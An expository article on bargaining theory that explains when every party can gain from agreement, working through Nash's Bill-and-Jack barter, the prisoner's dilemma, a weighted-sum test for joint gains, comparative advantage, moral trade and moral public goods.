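# Gains from trade as a precondition for cooperation: when can every party do better than by not agreeing?

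## What does it mean that every party can gain?

Bargaining theory is the part of game theory that studies how parties settle on one agreement when several would leave all of them better off than none. Suppose a seller would accept at least 5,000 dollars for a car and a buyer would pay up to 7,000. Any price in between leaves both better off than walking away, and they disagree only about which price it should be. Most of the theory is about that disagreement, and it usually starts from the assumption that some available outcome is strictly better for every party than no deal. That assumption would fail if the seller wanted at least 7,000 and the buyer would pay no more than 5,000, because no price would leave both better off.

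The modern form of the theory goes back to *The Bargaining Problem*, a short paper by the mathematician John Nash (1950). It describes a two-person bargaining situation as one where two individuals "have the opportunity to collaborate for mutual benefit in more than one way". The economist Ariel Rubinstein and his co-authors later remarked that nearly all human interaction counts as bargaining on this description. But the description excludes two people who have no mutual benefit within reach. *The Two Person Bargaining Problem*, a set of lecture notes by Narahari (2012), splits Nash's idea into three conditions: the parties can reach a mutually beneficial agreement, their interests conflict over which agreement to choose, and nobody can impose an agreement on a party without its approval.

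### The model and the condition

The model starts with a set of parties, a set of agreements they could reach, and an outcome that follows if they reach none. Each party has a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome, higher for the outcomes that party prefers. Bargaining usually involves risk, so the numbers have to rank gambles as well as certainties. Nash's illustration is a Mr Smith who knows that a coin toss tomorrow will bring him either a Buick or a Cadillac. If Smith ranks all such prospects consistently, then there are utilities for which the value of a gamble is the probability-weighted average of the values of its prizes:

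u(A with probability p, otherwise B) = p·u(A) + (1 − p)·u(B)

This average, the gamble's expected utility, gives the numbers a definite meaning for one person. If Smith's utilities are 0 for no car, 6 for the Buick and 10 for the Cadillac, he is indifferent between a certain Buick and a 60 per cent chance of the Cadillac.

The zero point and the size of a unit on the utility scale remain arbitrary, as they are in Celsius and Fahrenheit. If u describes Smith's preferences, so does a·u + b for any positive number a and any number b. A utility of 10 for Smith and 5 for his neighbour therefore does not show that Smith is happier or cares more.

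A payoff vector lists each party's utility in one outcome. The feasible set, F, contains all the payoff vectors the parties can bring about by acting together, and the disagreement point, d, is the payoff vector that results if they reach no agreement. Theorists nearly always assume that F is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its points, because parties who could agree on either of two outcomes could also agree to draw lots between them. They also assume that F is bounded and includes its edges, so that it contains a best point.

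In this notation, every party can gain if there is some x in F such that xᵢ > dᵢ for every party i. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) states this condition for any number of parties in a model of cooperation between agents who cannot communicate. Such an x is called a joint gain. The inequality is strict, and the same outcome must satisfy it for every party. Changing a party's utility scale from u to a·u + b, with a > 0, changes both sides of that party's inequality in the same way and doesn't affect whether it holds. The condition therefore doesn't require comparing one person's utility with another's, which is a large part of its appeal.

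### Bill and Jack

Nash's example is a barter between two people, Bill and Jack, who have goods but no money. For simplicity, he assumes that the utility of a bundle is the sum of the utilities of the goods in it.

| Good | Owner | Utility to Bill | Utility to Jack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book | Bill | 2 | 4 |
| Whip | Bill | 2 | 2 |
| Ball | Bill | 2 | 1 |
| Bat | Bill | 2 | 2 |
| Box | Bill | 4 | 1 |
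| Pen | Jack | 10 | 1 |
| Toy | Jack | 4 | 1 |
| Knife | Jack | 6 | 2 |
| Hat | Jack | 2 | 2 |

Without a trade, Bill and Jack each keep what they have. Bill's five goods are worth 12 to him and Jack's four are worth 6 to him, so the disagreement point is d = (12, 6). The nine goods can be divided between them in 512 ways, and F consists of the payoff vectors of all these allocations and of every lottery over them. The outcomes are easier to follow if we measure each man's gains from the disagreement point, as Nash does, so that d becomes (0, 0).

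In the simplest good trade, Bill gives Jack the book for the pen. Bill gives up 2 and receives 10, a gain of 8, while Jack gives up 1 and receives 4, a gain of 3. One such trade is enough to satisfy the condition that every party can gain. A few other trades show how little else we can infer from the condition.

| Bill gives | Jack gives | Bill's gain | Jack's gain | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
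| Book | Pen | 8 | 3 | 11 | 24 |
| Nothing | Pen | 10 | −1 | 9 | −10 |
| Book | Pen, toy, knife | 18 | 0 | 18 | 0 |
| Book, ball | Pen, toy, knife | 16 | 1 | 17 | 16 |
| Book, whip, ball, bat | Pen | 2 | 8 | 10 | 16 |
| Book, whip, bat | Pen, toy, knife | 14 | 4 | 18 | 56 |
| Book, whip, ball, bat | Pen, toy, knife | 12 | 5 | 17 | 60 |
| Box | Hat | −2 | −1 | −3 | 2 |

If Jack gives Bill his pen for nothing, the sum of their utilities rises by 9 but Jack is worse off, so a larger total doesn't mean that both gain. The total also depends on the scale chosen for each person's utilities. Multiplying Jack's utilities by 100 doesn't change his preferences, but the largest total then comes from giving him all nine goods.

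Trading the book for the pen, toy and knife produces a total gain of 18 in Nash's units, the highest of any allocation, but all of it goes to Bill. Jack is no better or worse off than before. This is a weak improvement, an outcome that gives at least one party more than its disagreement payoff and no party less. Every joint gain is a weak improvement, but not every weak improvement is a joint gain. The difference matters because a weak improvement can leave a party, like Jack here, with nothing to gain from taking part.

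The condition also has nothing to do with fairness. A trade that leaves Jack 1 ahead and Bill 16 ahead is a joint gain, and so is one that leaves Jack 8 ahead and Bill 2 ahead. The model doesn't provide a way to compare the two men's scales, so we can't tell from it whether 16 against 1 is unequal. Jack and Bill would disagree about which of these trades to make, but either would leave both of them better off than no trade.

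Pareto optimality is a separate condition from joint gain. An outcome is Pareto optimal if no party can be better off without another being worse off, and the Pareto frontier is the set of all Pareto optimal payoff vectors in F. The swap of book for pen is a joint gain but isn't Pareto optimal, since Bill and Jack can still move from (8, 3) to (12, 5). Giving Bill all nine goods is Pareto optimal, because any change takes something from him, but it isn't a joint gain, because it leaves Jack 6 below his disagreement payoff.

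### Nash's choice among the gains

The last column of the table shows the product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point, and the Nash bargaining solution is the feasible outcome that maximises this product. In that outcome, Bill gives the book, whip, ball and bat, and Jack gives the pen, toy and knife, for gains of 12 and 5. The product, 12 × 5 = 60, is the highest that Bill and Jack can reach, with or without lotteries.

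Nash laid down four requirements for any reasonable solution and showed that only maximizing the product of the parties' gains meets them all. The solution should not be an outcome that both parties could improve on. It should not depend on the arbitrary zero and unit of either party's utility scale. If the situation is symmetrical, the parties should gain equally. And if they would choose an outcome from a large set of possibilities, they should still choose it when some of the others are removed, a requirement now known as independence of irrelevant alternatives.

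Bill and Jack's numbers illustrate the proof. Dividing Bill's gains by 12 and Jack's by 5 changes only the units, and it puts the trade with the highest product at (1, 1). In the new units, no feasible pair of gains adds up to more than 2. The sum is largest when each good goes to whoever has the higher rescaled value for it, so Jack gets the book, whip, ball, bat and hat and Bill gets the rest, which is Nash's trade. Now suppose the feasible set were a large square containing F, symmetrical between the two parties, with one side along the line where the gains add up to 2. Symmetry and efficiency would then require the answer (1, 1). F is part of that square and contains (1, 1), so by independence of irrelevant alternatives (1, 1) is also the answer for F. In the original units, that is a gain of 12 for Bill and 5 for Jack.

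In those rescaled units, the parties gain equally and the sum of their gains is as large as possible. Narahari shows that whenever a joint gain exists, there is some choice of units in which the Nash solution meets both standards. It may not meet either in the original units. Here, the Nash solution selects a trade whose gains sum to 17 over the trade with gains of 14 and 4, which sum to the maximum of 18.

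### Trade without goods

The definitions do not mention goods. Narahari opens with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two suspects must each decide separately whether to confess. The numbers can stand for years in prison, written as negatives, with suspect A's payoff first.

| | B stays silent | B confesses |
|---|---|---|
| A stays silent | −2, −2 | −10, −1 |
| A confesses | −1, −10 | −5, −5 |

A does better by confessing whether B stays silent (−1 against −2) or confesses (−5 against −10), and the same holds for B. Both confessing is therefore a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no party can gain by changing only its own action. If we take that equilibrium as the disagreement point, which is one common choice among several, then d = (−5, −5). If both stay silent, the payoffs are (−2, −2), so each suspect gets 3 more than at d.

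Each suspect agrees to stay silent in exchange for the other's silence. Starting from two confessions, A's switch to silence lowers A's payoff by 5 and raises B's by 4. B's switch then lowers B's payoff by 1 and raises A's by 8. Each ends up 3 ahead, although neither switch benefits the suspect who makes it, which is why Narahari speaks of the incentive to sign a contract. The example also shows that an agreement can seem cooperative without benefiting both parties. Suppose the two agreed to toss a coin, with the winner confessing and the loser staying silent. Each would face an even chance of −1 or −10, for an expected payoff of −5.5, which is worse than the −5 each would get without an agreement.

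### How the condition entered the theory

Just before stating his requirements, Nash limited his attention to cases with "a possibility that both individuals could gain from the situation". A remark in brackets widens this considerably to include cases where only one person benefits in the end, because the fair bargain might be an agreement to use a random method to decide who gains. For example, two people might be able to claim a single concert ticket only if both sign for it. The payoff vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), with d = (0, 0), so no sure outcome gives both of them more than 0. A coin toss gives each an expected utility of ½, which is more than they get by disagreeing. The condition therefore requires a gain in expectation at the moment of agreeing, even though the loser of the toss ends up with only the disagreement payoff.

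Later writers moved the assumption into the definition of a bargaining problem. Osborne (2018), in *ECO2030*, his slides for a graduate microeconomics course, defines a bargaining problem as a feasible set and a disagreement point for which "some agreement is better for both players than disagreement". He describes this as the standard approach and refers students to Osborne and Rubinstein's *Bargaining and markets* (1990). By this definition, a situation without a joint gain is not a bargaining problem and falls outside the theory.

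Roger Myerson's textbook takes the other route, and Narahari follows it closely. Narahari's definition of a bargaining problem requires only that some feasible outcome be at least as good as disagreement for both players, and disagreement itself can be that outcome. He then calls the problem "essential" if at least one feasible outcome is strictly better than disagreement for both, and treats the inessential case separately. The term appears earlier in John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), the book on which Nash built. Its table of contents, available on the MAA website, lists a section on "inessential and essential games".

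Suppose two parties can pay each other freely and each values money in proportion to its amount. Let v₁ and v₂ be what they get on their own, and v₁₂ the most they can make together. They can then agree on any amounts x₁ and x₂ with x₁ + x₂ ≤ v₁₂, so both can gain exactly when v₁₂ > v₁ + v₂. If both get more than they would alone, the total must exceed v₁ + v₂, and if there is a surplus, they can split it so that both gain. With more parties, the worth of the whole group must likewise exceed the sum of what its members get alone. A larger total lets everyone gain here because the parties can pay each other, as Bill could compensate Jack for the pen if he had any money.

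In *The Bargaining Problem*, a talk for a general audience, Housman (2025) had pairs of people negotiate over 10 dollars and a bag of chocolate. If they failed to agree, person A got 4 dollars and person B got nothing. Without the chocolate, the surplus from agreeing is 10 − 4 − 0 = 6 dollars. The Nash solution gives each party its disagreement payoff plus half the surplus, so A gets 7 dollars and B gets 3. If A had received the full 10 dollars without an agreement, no split of the money could have made both better off.

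### Why the product needs a joint gain

The Nash product depends on the condition. Trading the box for the hat leaves Bill and Jack worse off, by 2 and by 1, but the product is positive because multiplying two negative numbers gives a positive one. The maximisation must therefore exclude outcomes that leave anyone below the disagreement point. If F contains no joint gain, at least one party's gain is zero in every remaining outcome, so every product is zero and all of these outcomes tie.

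Suppose Jack owns a pen that is worthless to him and worth 10 to Bill, and Bill owns nothing Jack wants. Jack cannot gain, so the product of their gains is zero whether he keeps the pen, gives it to Bill or tosses a coin to decide. Maximising the product therefore gives no reason to prefer giving Bill the pen over leaving it wasted with Jack. With three parties the problem is worse, because if one of them cannot gain, the product is zero however much the other two could gain.

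For two parties in the inessential case, Narahari gets an answer not from the product but by also requiring that the solution be Pareto optimal and leave neither party below disagreement. This selects the outcome that is best for the one party who can gain, in which Jack gives Bill the pen. When both parties can gain, it is enough to require that no other outcome be better for both, and the rule that nobody falls below the disagreement point is no longer needed as a separate axiom.

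## When does an outcome exist that is better for everyone?

A single trade, such as Bill's book for Jack's pen, is enough to show that a joint gain exists. Showing that none exists is harder, because F usually contains infinitely many payoff vectors and we can't check them all one by one. But by a standard result about convex sets, either a joint gain or suitable weights must exist, and both can't exist at once. We can therefore prove that there is no joint gain by finding such weights.

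Give each party i a weight wᵢ that is zero or positive, with at least one weight above zero, and score every outcome x by the weighted sum w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ. Suppose F is convex and compact (bounded, with its edges included) and contains d. Then exactly one of these statements is true:

- Some x in F has xᵢ > dᵢ for every party i.
- For some choice of weights, no outcome in F has a higher weighted sum than d.

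The weights depend on the units of utility, so they don't measure how much anyone matters. If we multiply Jack's utilities by 100 and divide his weight by 100, every score stays the same.

Bill and Jack's barter shows how to use it. Suppose that not trading maximized the weighted sum of their utilities for some weights, b for Bill and j for Jack. Giving Jack the book lowers Bill's utility by 2 and raises Jack's by 4. This cannot raise the sum, so 2b ≥ 4j. Giving Bill the pen lowers Jack's utility by 1 and raises Bill's by 10, so j ≥ 10b. Then j ≥ 10b ≥ 20j, which is impossible unless both weights are zero. Some trade must therefore benefit both, even if nobody has proposed one yet. Once they have made Nash's trade, they cannot both do better. The weights 1/12 for Bill and 1/5 for Jack, which rescaled their gains earlier, show this.

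### Why the test works

The two statements cannot both be true. If x is a joint gain, every difference xᵢ − dᵢ is positive, so x has a higher weighted sum than d for every permitted choice of weights.

We still have to show that suitable weights exist whenever there is no joint gain. With two parties, we can plot party 1's utility horizontally and party 2's vertically. The points that are strictly better than d for both parties fill a quadrant, Q, above and to the right of d. If there is no joint gain, F and Q have no point in common. Both sets are convex, and a straight line can always separate two convex sets that do not overlap. With three parties the line becomes a plane, and with more it becomes a hyperplane, the equivalent in higher dimensions.

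To see why such a line exists, shift Q a small distance up and to the right and include its edges, which leaves a gap between it and F. Let p in F and q in the shifted quadrant be as close together as possible, and draw the line through p at right angles to the segment pq. No point of F lies on q's side of this line. If some point x of F did, F would contain the segment from p to x, because F is convex, and the points of that segment near p would be closer to q than p is. For the same reason, the shifted quadrant lies on the far side of the parallel line through q. As the shift shrinks towards zero, the slopes of the lines may keep changing, but some sequence of them converges to a limit, and a line with that limiting slope separates F from Q.

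Writing w·x for the weighted sum, this means that there are numbers w₁, …, wₙ, not all zero, and a number c such that

w·x ≤ c for every x in F, and w·y ≥ c for every y in Q.

None of the weights can be negative. If w₁ were negative, we could increase y₁ while staying in Q until w·y fell below c. The same argument applies to every other weight.

The payoff vector d also reaches the highest weighted sum, c. Since d is in F, w·d ≤ c. For any ε > 0, the point that gives every party ε more than d is in Q, so w·d + ε(w₁ + … + wₙ) ≥ c. This holds however small ε is, so w·d ≥ c. Hence w·d = c, and no outcome in F has a higher weighted sum than d, which completes the proof.

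Border (2019) proves a more general version of this result in the lecture notes *Constrained optima and Lagrangean saddlepoints*, and credits it to Fan, Glicksberg and Hoffman (1957), in *Systems of inequalities involving convex functions*. In that version, the parties choose from a convex set of actions and their utilities are concave, which means that a mixture of two actions is worth at least the corresponding average of their utilities. The payoff vectors then need not form a convex set. If people are dividing money or land, for example, and nobody values an extra unit more than the one before, the test works without lotteries. The test can fail when the parties cannot mix outcomes and these conditions do not hold.

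Border also gives a restatement that he attributes to Samuel Karlin. A joint gain exists exactly when, for every choice of weights, some outcome has a higher weighted sum than d. This outcome may differ from one choice of weights to another. For example, putting all the weight on Bill favors giving him Jack's pen for nothing, and putting all the weight on Jack favors the reverse. Convexity guarantees that, when this condition holds, a single outcome is better for both.

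### Situations without a joint gain

Two parties have strictly opposed interests if one prefers x to y exactly when the other prefers y to x. If this holds for lotteries as well as for sure outcomes, their utilities satisfy u₂ = −αu₁ + β for some positive α, as Khan, Pedersen and Schrittesser (2024) prove in *Two-Person Adversarial Games are Zero-Sum*. The weighted sum αu₁ + u₂ then equals β for every outcome, so everything in F, including d, maximises it, and no joint gain exists. Game theorists had relied on the step from opposed preferences to a constant sum since the 1950s, but Khan and colleagues trace its first proof to 2009, when Adler, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou established it for games with finitely many actions.

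The condition about lotteries is essential. Suppose the only sure outcomes are (4, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 4), with d = (1, 1). The parties rank these three in opposite orders, but a coin toss between (4, 0) and (0, 4) is worth 2 to each of them, so both prefer the toss to d.

The essay *“Zero Sum” is a misnomer* criticises the usual name for strict opposition, "zero-sum". In the game of matching pennies, two players each call heads or tails. One wins a point if the calls match, and the other wins a point if they differ, so the payoffs always add up to 1. If we multiply one player's utilities by 100, the payoffs add up to either 100 or 1, but the game is the same. Under any rescaling, the outcomes still lie on a straight line that slopes downwards.

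With three or more parties, a constant weighted sum of payoffs rules out an outcome that is better for everyone, but two parties may still gain at the expense of a third. Any two-player game becomes zero-sum if we add a third player whose payoff is minus the total of the other two.

Parties who want exactly the same thing may also have no joint gain. Their outcomes lie on a line that slopes upwards, and if d is at the top, neither can do better. If d is lower down, both gain by moving up, and they have nothing to bargain over except perhaps how to get there. In Treutlein's model of cooperation without communication, agents cannot trade if they are certain that all the others are of their own type, with the same values and options.

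A joint gain is also impossible if one party is already as well off as it can be. Let F be the unit square, so that each party can get anything from 0 to 1 whatever the other gets, and let d = (1, 0). The second party could gain a full unit without making the first worse off, but the first cannot gain, so they cannot both gain. The weights (1, 0) prove this, because they make each outcome's score equal to the first party's utility, which is 1 at d and never higher. Any positive weight on the second party would make (1, 1) score higher than d, so only (1, 0) and its positive multiples work.

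This is why the test has to allow weights of zero. If it required positive weights, the unit square would have neither a joint gain nor suitable weights. But allowing zero weights means that the test cannot detect weak improvements. Suppose that F is instead a disc of radius 1 centred on (0, 0), again with d = (1, 0). The weights are still (1, 0), but d is now Pareto optimal because anything that helps the second party makes the first party worse off.

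*Characterizing Pareto Optima* (Che, Kim and colleagues, 2020) gives a procedure that tells the two situations apart. It maximises a series of weighted sums, keeping only the highest-scoring outcomes after each round, and gives every party positive weight in the last round. An outcome is Pareto optimal exactly when it survives some such sequence. In the square, the weights (1, 0) leave the whole right-hand edge tied, and the next round eliminates d in favour of (1, 1). In the disc, d is the only outcome left after the round with weights (1, 0).

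### Trading at different rates

The test becomes easier to apply when each party's utility is a sum of separate contributions from each party's action, a property called additive separability. If uᵢⱼ(aⱼ) is what party j's action contributes to party i's utility, then

uᵢ(a₁, …, aₙ) = uᵢ₁(a₁) + … + uᵢₙ(aₙ).

Bill and Jack's barter is additively separable, because the pen is worth 10 to Bill whatever he does with the book. This isn't true of Narahari's prisoner's dilemma, where staying silent instead of confessing lowers suspect A's payoff by 5 if B confesses but by only 1 if B stays silent. Treutlein assumes additive separability for many of his results, but notes that it also excludes anyone who cares about the average happiness of all beings, because an action's effect on the average depends on everything else that happens.

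Under additive separability, each party's action contributes its own payoff vector, and the outcome is the sum of these vectors. A weighted sum of the parties' payoffs is therefore maximized exactly when each party's contribution to it is maximized. So if there is no joint gain, there must be a single set of weights under which every party's contribution to d is the best that party could make.

Whether both parties can gain depends on the rates at which they can give each other utility. Suppose party 1 can give party 2 three units of utility for every unit it gives up, while party 2 must give up two units for every unit it gives party 1. If party 2 gives up 2 units, party 1 gains 1. If party 1 gives up 0.8 in return, party 2 gains 2.4. Party 1 ends up 0.2 ahead and party 2 ends up 0.4 ahead. Both would also gain if party 1 gave up any other amount between ⅔ and 1. If party 1 could give party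 2 only two units for every unit it gave up, no exchange at these rates could help both.

Economists call such a rate a marginal rate of substitution. Here it is the amount of party 2's utility that a party can exchange for one unit of party 1's by changing its action. It is also the slope of that party's frontier, the edge of the set of payoff vectors it can contribute. Whenever the two slopes differ, both parties can gain by moving along their frontiers in opposite directions. If party 2's rate were higher, both would gain by doing less for each other, provided they were already doing something for each other. Changing the units of either party's utility multiplies both rates by the same number, so it cannot change which is higher.

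### Alice and Bob

Treutlein illustrates this with two people who can spend a resource on either person's goals. Alice has 10 units and Bob has 5. Each unit spent on Alice's goals, by either of them, gives her 1 unit of utility. Bob's goals have diminishing returns, and a person who spends y units on them produces √(2y) units of utility for him. If A and B are the amounts that Alice and Bob spend on Alice's goals, the utilities are

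u(Alice) = A + B

u(Bob) = √(2(10 − A)) + √(2(5 − B)).

If each party spends everything on its own goals, A = 10 and B = 0, so d = (10, √10), or about (10, 3.16).

At that point their rates are far apart. If Bob moves a small amount of resources to Alice's goals, he loses about 0.32 units of utility for each unit she gains. If Alice does the same for Bob, she can lose 0.02 to produce 0.2 for him, ten times what she gives up, and the ratio is higher for smaller amounts. If she spends half a unit on his goals and he spends one unit on hers, Alice loses 0.5 and gains 1, while Bob loses 0.33 and gains 1.

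| Alice spends on Bob's goals | Bob spends on his own goals | Alice's utility | Bob's utility | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 3.16 | Disagreement point |
| 0.5 | 4 | 10.5 | 3.83 | A small trade |
| 1.85 | 1.85 | 11.31 | 3.84 | Nash bargaining solution |
| 1.125 | 3.125 | 10.75 | 4 | Different weights (1.5 and 2.5) |
| 2 | 2 | 11 | 4 | Same weights (2 and 2) |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 14 | 2 | Same weights (1 and 1) |

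They can keep improving on the small trade until their rates are equal, which happens when both spend the same amount on Bob's goals. At one such point, the Nash bargaining solution, Alice spends about 8.15 units on her own goals, Bob spends about 3.15 on hers, and each spends the remaining 1.85 on Bob's goals. Alice gains 1.31 and Bob gains 0.68. Their situation is zero-sum in resources, since the total stock stays at 15 units, but not in utility, because the first units that Alice spends on Bob's goals do more for him than the last units he was spending himself.

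### Why everyone must use the same weights

In the last three rows of the table, Alice and Bob instead each maximise a weighted sum of both utilities, in which Alice's utility has weight 1 and Bob's has weight λ. Each then spends resource on Bob's goals until that spending has produced λ units of utility for him, which takes λ²/2 units of resource. If Alice uses λ = 1.5 and Bob uses λ = 2.5, the result is (10.75, 4). If both use λ = 2, it is (11, 4), so Alice does better and Bob does no worse. When they used different weights, Bob was spending some resource on his own goals when Alice could have produced the same benefit for him with less.

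Treutlein proves that, for any number of parties with additively separable utilities, the outcome is Pareto optimal if all parties maximise the same weighted sum of utilities, with every weight positive. The outcome is not Pareto optimal if two parties use weights in different proportions and the parties' individual sets have smooth boundaries.

When the parties' weights are equal, each party maximizes its contribution to the same weighted sum, so the total is also maximized. Any outcome that helped one party without hurting another would have a larger total, so no such outcome exists. Treutlein proves the converse with Lagrange multipliers, but the weights test gives a shorter proof. A smooth boundary has only one slope at each point, so each point is best for only one set of weights, up to scale. If two parties are at points with different weights, no single set of weights makes both points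 best. Taking the actual outcome as d, the test then implies that some other outcome is strictly better for every party, including those whose weights already agreed.

The smoothness assumption matters because at a corner of a frontier, many different weights select the same point. Bill and Jack can trade only whole goods, so their frontiers have many corners. Nash's trade is the best outcome for any weight on Jack between two and three times the weight on Bill. Bill could use a ratio of 2.2 and Jack 2.8, and they would still arrive at the same Pareto optimal trade.

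Agreeing on weights doesn't ensure that everyone gains, either. If Alice and Bob both give their utilities equal weight in the units above, they reach (14, 2), which is Pareto optimal but leaves Bob worse off than at the disagreement point. Both gain only if the shared λ is between about 1.58 and 2.24. The Nash bargaining solution corresponds to a λ of 1.92, which is also the ratio of Alice's gain to Bob's.

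### The cheap first concession

A purely self-interested party gives all the weight to its own utility, so two such parties use very different weights, (1, 0) and (0, 1). If their frontiers are smooth, a joint gain must be available, and Treutlein observes that a self-interested party loses no utility at the margin from its first concession.

He takes the idea from Hanson (2012), in *Marginal charity*. People and organisations choose prices, qualities and locations to maximise some private gain, and the rest of the world's gain usually peaks at a different choice. The private gain curve is flat at its peak, so a small step towards the other peak barely reduces the private gain, while everyone else's gain is still rising. EA Forum's *Marginal charity* gives the example of a developer who estimates that 12 storeys would be the most profitable height for a building and builds 13. The developer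 loses so little profit that, from the outside, the decision looks no more altruistic than the purely selfish one.

In Alice's case, giving Bob g units of utility lowers her own utility by g²/2. She loses 0.005 from a gift of 0.1, and a hundred times as much from a gift ten times as large. Bob's first small gift lowers his utility by 0.32 for each unit Alice receives, because his frontier has a corner at the disagreement point. They can still trade because Alice can compensate him with so little loss to herself.

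How far the parties can go beyond the first concession depends on how sharply their frontiers curve. Suppose that each of two parties can give the other g units at a cost of kg²/2, where a larger k means a sharper curve. If both do so, each gains

g − kg²/2,

which is largest at g = 1/k, where it equals 1/(2k). With k = 1, each party gives 1 unit and ends up half a unit ahead. With k = 100, the first tiny concession is still almost free, but the cost rises so quickly that the best exchange is 0.01 units each way, for a gain of 0.005. (The value of k depends on the units of utility, so it is large only in comparison with whatever else is at stake for the parties.)

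80,000 Hours' *Tiny steps towards an incrementally better world* (2013) makes the related point that a given step is worth more when the private and social optimums are far apart. Treutlein likewise notes that if the frontiers curve strongly at the disagreement point, the Pareto optimal trades lie close to it and almost no trade is possible. With k = 100, the private and social optimums are very close together. The condition for a joint gain still holds, but if reaching an agreement lowered each party's payoff by more than 0.005, neither would have a reason to try.

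## Where do the gains come from, and how large are they?

Two parties can both gain whenever they can give each other utility at different rates. How much they can gain depends on why the rates differ. The rates may differ because the parties want different things, are good at different things, or have more of something than they can use well. Parties who differ in none of these ways may still gain if they all value something that none of them would provide alone.

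### Tastes and abilities

Suppose Ann and Ben each have one apple and one banana. An apple is worth two bananas to Ann, and a banana is worth two apples to Ben, so we can write their utilities as

u(Ann) = ⅔ × apples + ⅓ × bananas

u(Ben) = ⅓ × apples + ⅔ × bananas.

Ann and Ben each start with a utility of 1. If Ann swaps her banana for Ben's apple, each ends up with two of their favourite fruit and a utility of 4/3. The amount of fruit is the same, but each piece now belongs to the person who likes it more. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), who give this example in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, add that both could still gain if the trade itself used up some of the fruit. With these numbers, it could use up any amount less than a quarter.

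People with the same tastes can gain too, if their abilities differ. Suppose A can make 6 loaves of bread or 6 lengths of cloth in a day, or any mixture in between, while B can make only 1 loaf or 2 lengths. Both can gain from trade even though A is better at making both goods. To make a length of cloth, A gives up one loaf, while B gives up only half a loaf. If A buys cloth from B at 0.75 loaves per length, A gives up a quarter of a loaf less than by making it, and B gets a quarter of a loaf more than by baking instead.

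| | Bread | Cloth |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | 3 | 3 |
| A after trading | 3.25 | 3 |
| B alone | 0.5 | 1 |
| B after trading | 0.75 | 1 |

B spends the whole day making two lengths of cloth, keeps one and trades the other to A for three quarters of a loaf. A now has to make only two lengths and bakes four loaves in the remaining time. Each ends up with as much cloth as before and a quarter of a loaf more.

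Economists call this comparative advantage. Any price between half a loaf and one loaf would leave both better off, and the price determines how they share the gain. If B could make 1 loaf or 1 length a day, a length of cloth would cost each of them one loaf, and no price would help both, even though A would still be six times as productive. The gain is also limited by how little B can make. B's two lengths save A two loaves and cost B one, so the two of them can never gain more than one loaf a day between them. (All this assumes that A has to pay for the cloth and can't simply take it.)

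### Diminishing returns

Two parties with the same abilities and equal resources can gain from trade if the first units they spend on a goal do more for it than the last. Suppose each has 100 units to spend in its own region, cares about what happens in both regions, and has a goal that the other doesn't share. Suppose also that spending x units on a goal in one region produces √x utility for the party with that goal. If each spends everything on its own goal, each gets √100 = 10. If each spends half its units on the other's goal, each gets √50 from its own region and √50 from the other's, or about 14.1, which is 41 per cent more.

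The gain is larger if returns diminish faster. If x units of spending produce ln x units of utility, where ln is the natural logarithm, each party gets 4.6 alone and 7.8 if both split their spending, a gain of 70 per cent. These percentages depend on where utility is set to zero, which is at no spending on the square-root scale and at one unit of spending on the logarithmic scale.

For splitting to help, the returns have to diminish separately in each region. If a party's utility were the square root of everything spent on its goal anywhere, splitting would give it √(50 + 50), which is still 10, because the parties would only be swapping one unit for another. Treutlein's model assumes additive separability, which excludes such a utility function, so it leaves out some parties who would gain nothing from the exchange.

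### When the frontier is straight

Suppose two parties each own half of a resource, value every unit of it equally, and want to use it for different things. If we measure payoffs as shares of the resource, the disagreement point is d = (½, ½) and the Pareto frontier is the line x₁ + x₂ = 1. Since d is already on the frontier, no trade can make both parties better off.

Two parties with different moral aims can both gain if some use of their resources serves both aims. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), a research note about how people might use resources in the far future, gives the example of two people who each control a galaxy. One cares about pleasure and the other about freedom. The first could make the society in their galaxy much freer with little loss of pleasure, and the second could make theirs happier with little loss of freedom. An exchange like this between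 people with different moral aims is called moral trade.

If two parties each control a galaxy, and a compromise society gives each party 80 per cent of what it could get from a galaxy devoted to its own aim, then adopting the compromise in both galaxies gives each party 0.8 from each galaxy, or 1.6 in total instead of 1. If the compromise gave each party less than 50 per cent, both would be worse off. Even a perfect compromise would only double what each has, so Forethought considers the gains from this kind of trade limited when values are linear. A hundredfold gain would require a single use of resources that is close to ideal for a hundred different value systems at once, and in most cases there probably isn't one.

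### Goods that everyone values a little

Much larger gains are possible if people share some values. People benefit from a public good whether or not they helped pay for it. Forethought uses Paul Christiano's term "moral public good" for something that many people want to exist for moral reasons, such as an end to factory farming. It credits Milton Friedman with first identifying the problem of paying for such goods.

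In the note's main example, a million people each own a galaxy. Each person can fill their galaxy with simulations of themselves, which nobody else values, or with something everyone values, such as flourishing civilisations. Each person values a galaxy of simulations a thousand times as much as a galaxy of the shared good. Acting alone, everyone chooses simulations. If they all switch, each person gives up one galaxy worth 1,000 and gets a million worth 1 each, which is a thousand times better by that person's own standards.

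If n people each value their private project k times as much as the shared good, switching to the shared good multiplies each person's utility by n/k. With k at 1,000, switching would only double each person's utility in a group of 2,000, and everyone in a group of 500 would lose. The thousandfold gain comes from assuming a thousand times as many people as are needed to break even.

A second example in the note has less dramatic numbers. Ten billion people share 100 trillion dollars, or 10,000 dollars each. A person who spends x dollars on basic goods and y on private projects, in a world that spends g in total on the shared good, has the utility

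√x + 0.025y + (5 × 10⁻¹²)g.

Without an agreement, each person spends 400 dollars on basics and 9,600 on private projects, for a utility of 260. If all ten billion people coordinate, the shared good receives ten billion dollars for every dollar each person contributes. Each then spends 100 dollars on basics and 9,900 on the shared good, for a utility of 505, which is not quite double. Here k is five billion, so ten billion people are only twice as many as they need to break even.

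The gain also depends on people having a value in common. Forethought is unsure whether they will, and whether their values will be linear. People who always spend a fixed share of their budget on each kind of good, as many seem to today, wouldn't put more into the shared good just because an agreement made it cheaper. Each person would also be even better off if everyone else paid and they didn't, a problem that governments solve with taxes.

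### Bets

Ann thinks there is a 0.7 probability of rain tomorrow, and Ben thinks it is 0.3. They make an even bet of one unit, which Ben pays if it rains and Ann pays if it doesn't. Ann expects to gain 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, and so does Ben. The bet is a joint gain if we calculate each party's expected utility from its own beliefs, but it doesn't increase the total they have to share, because one of them will lose exactly what the other wins. If they raise the stake to 100, each expects to gain 40, but the total still doesn't change.

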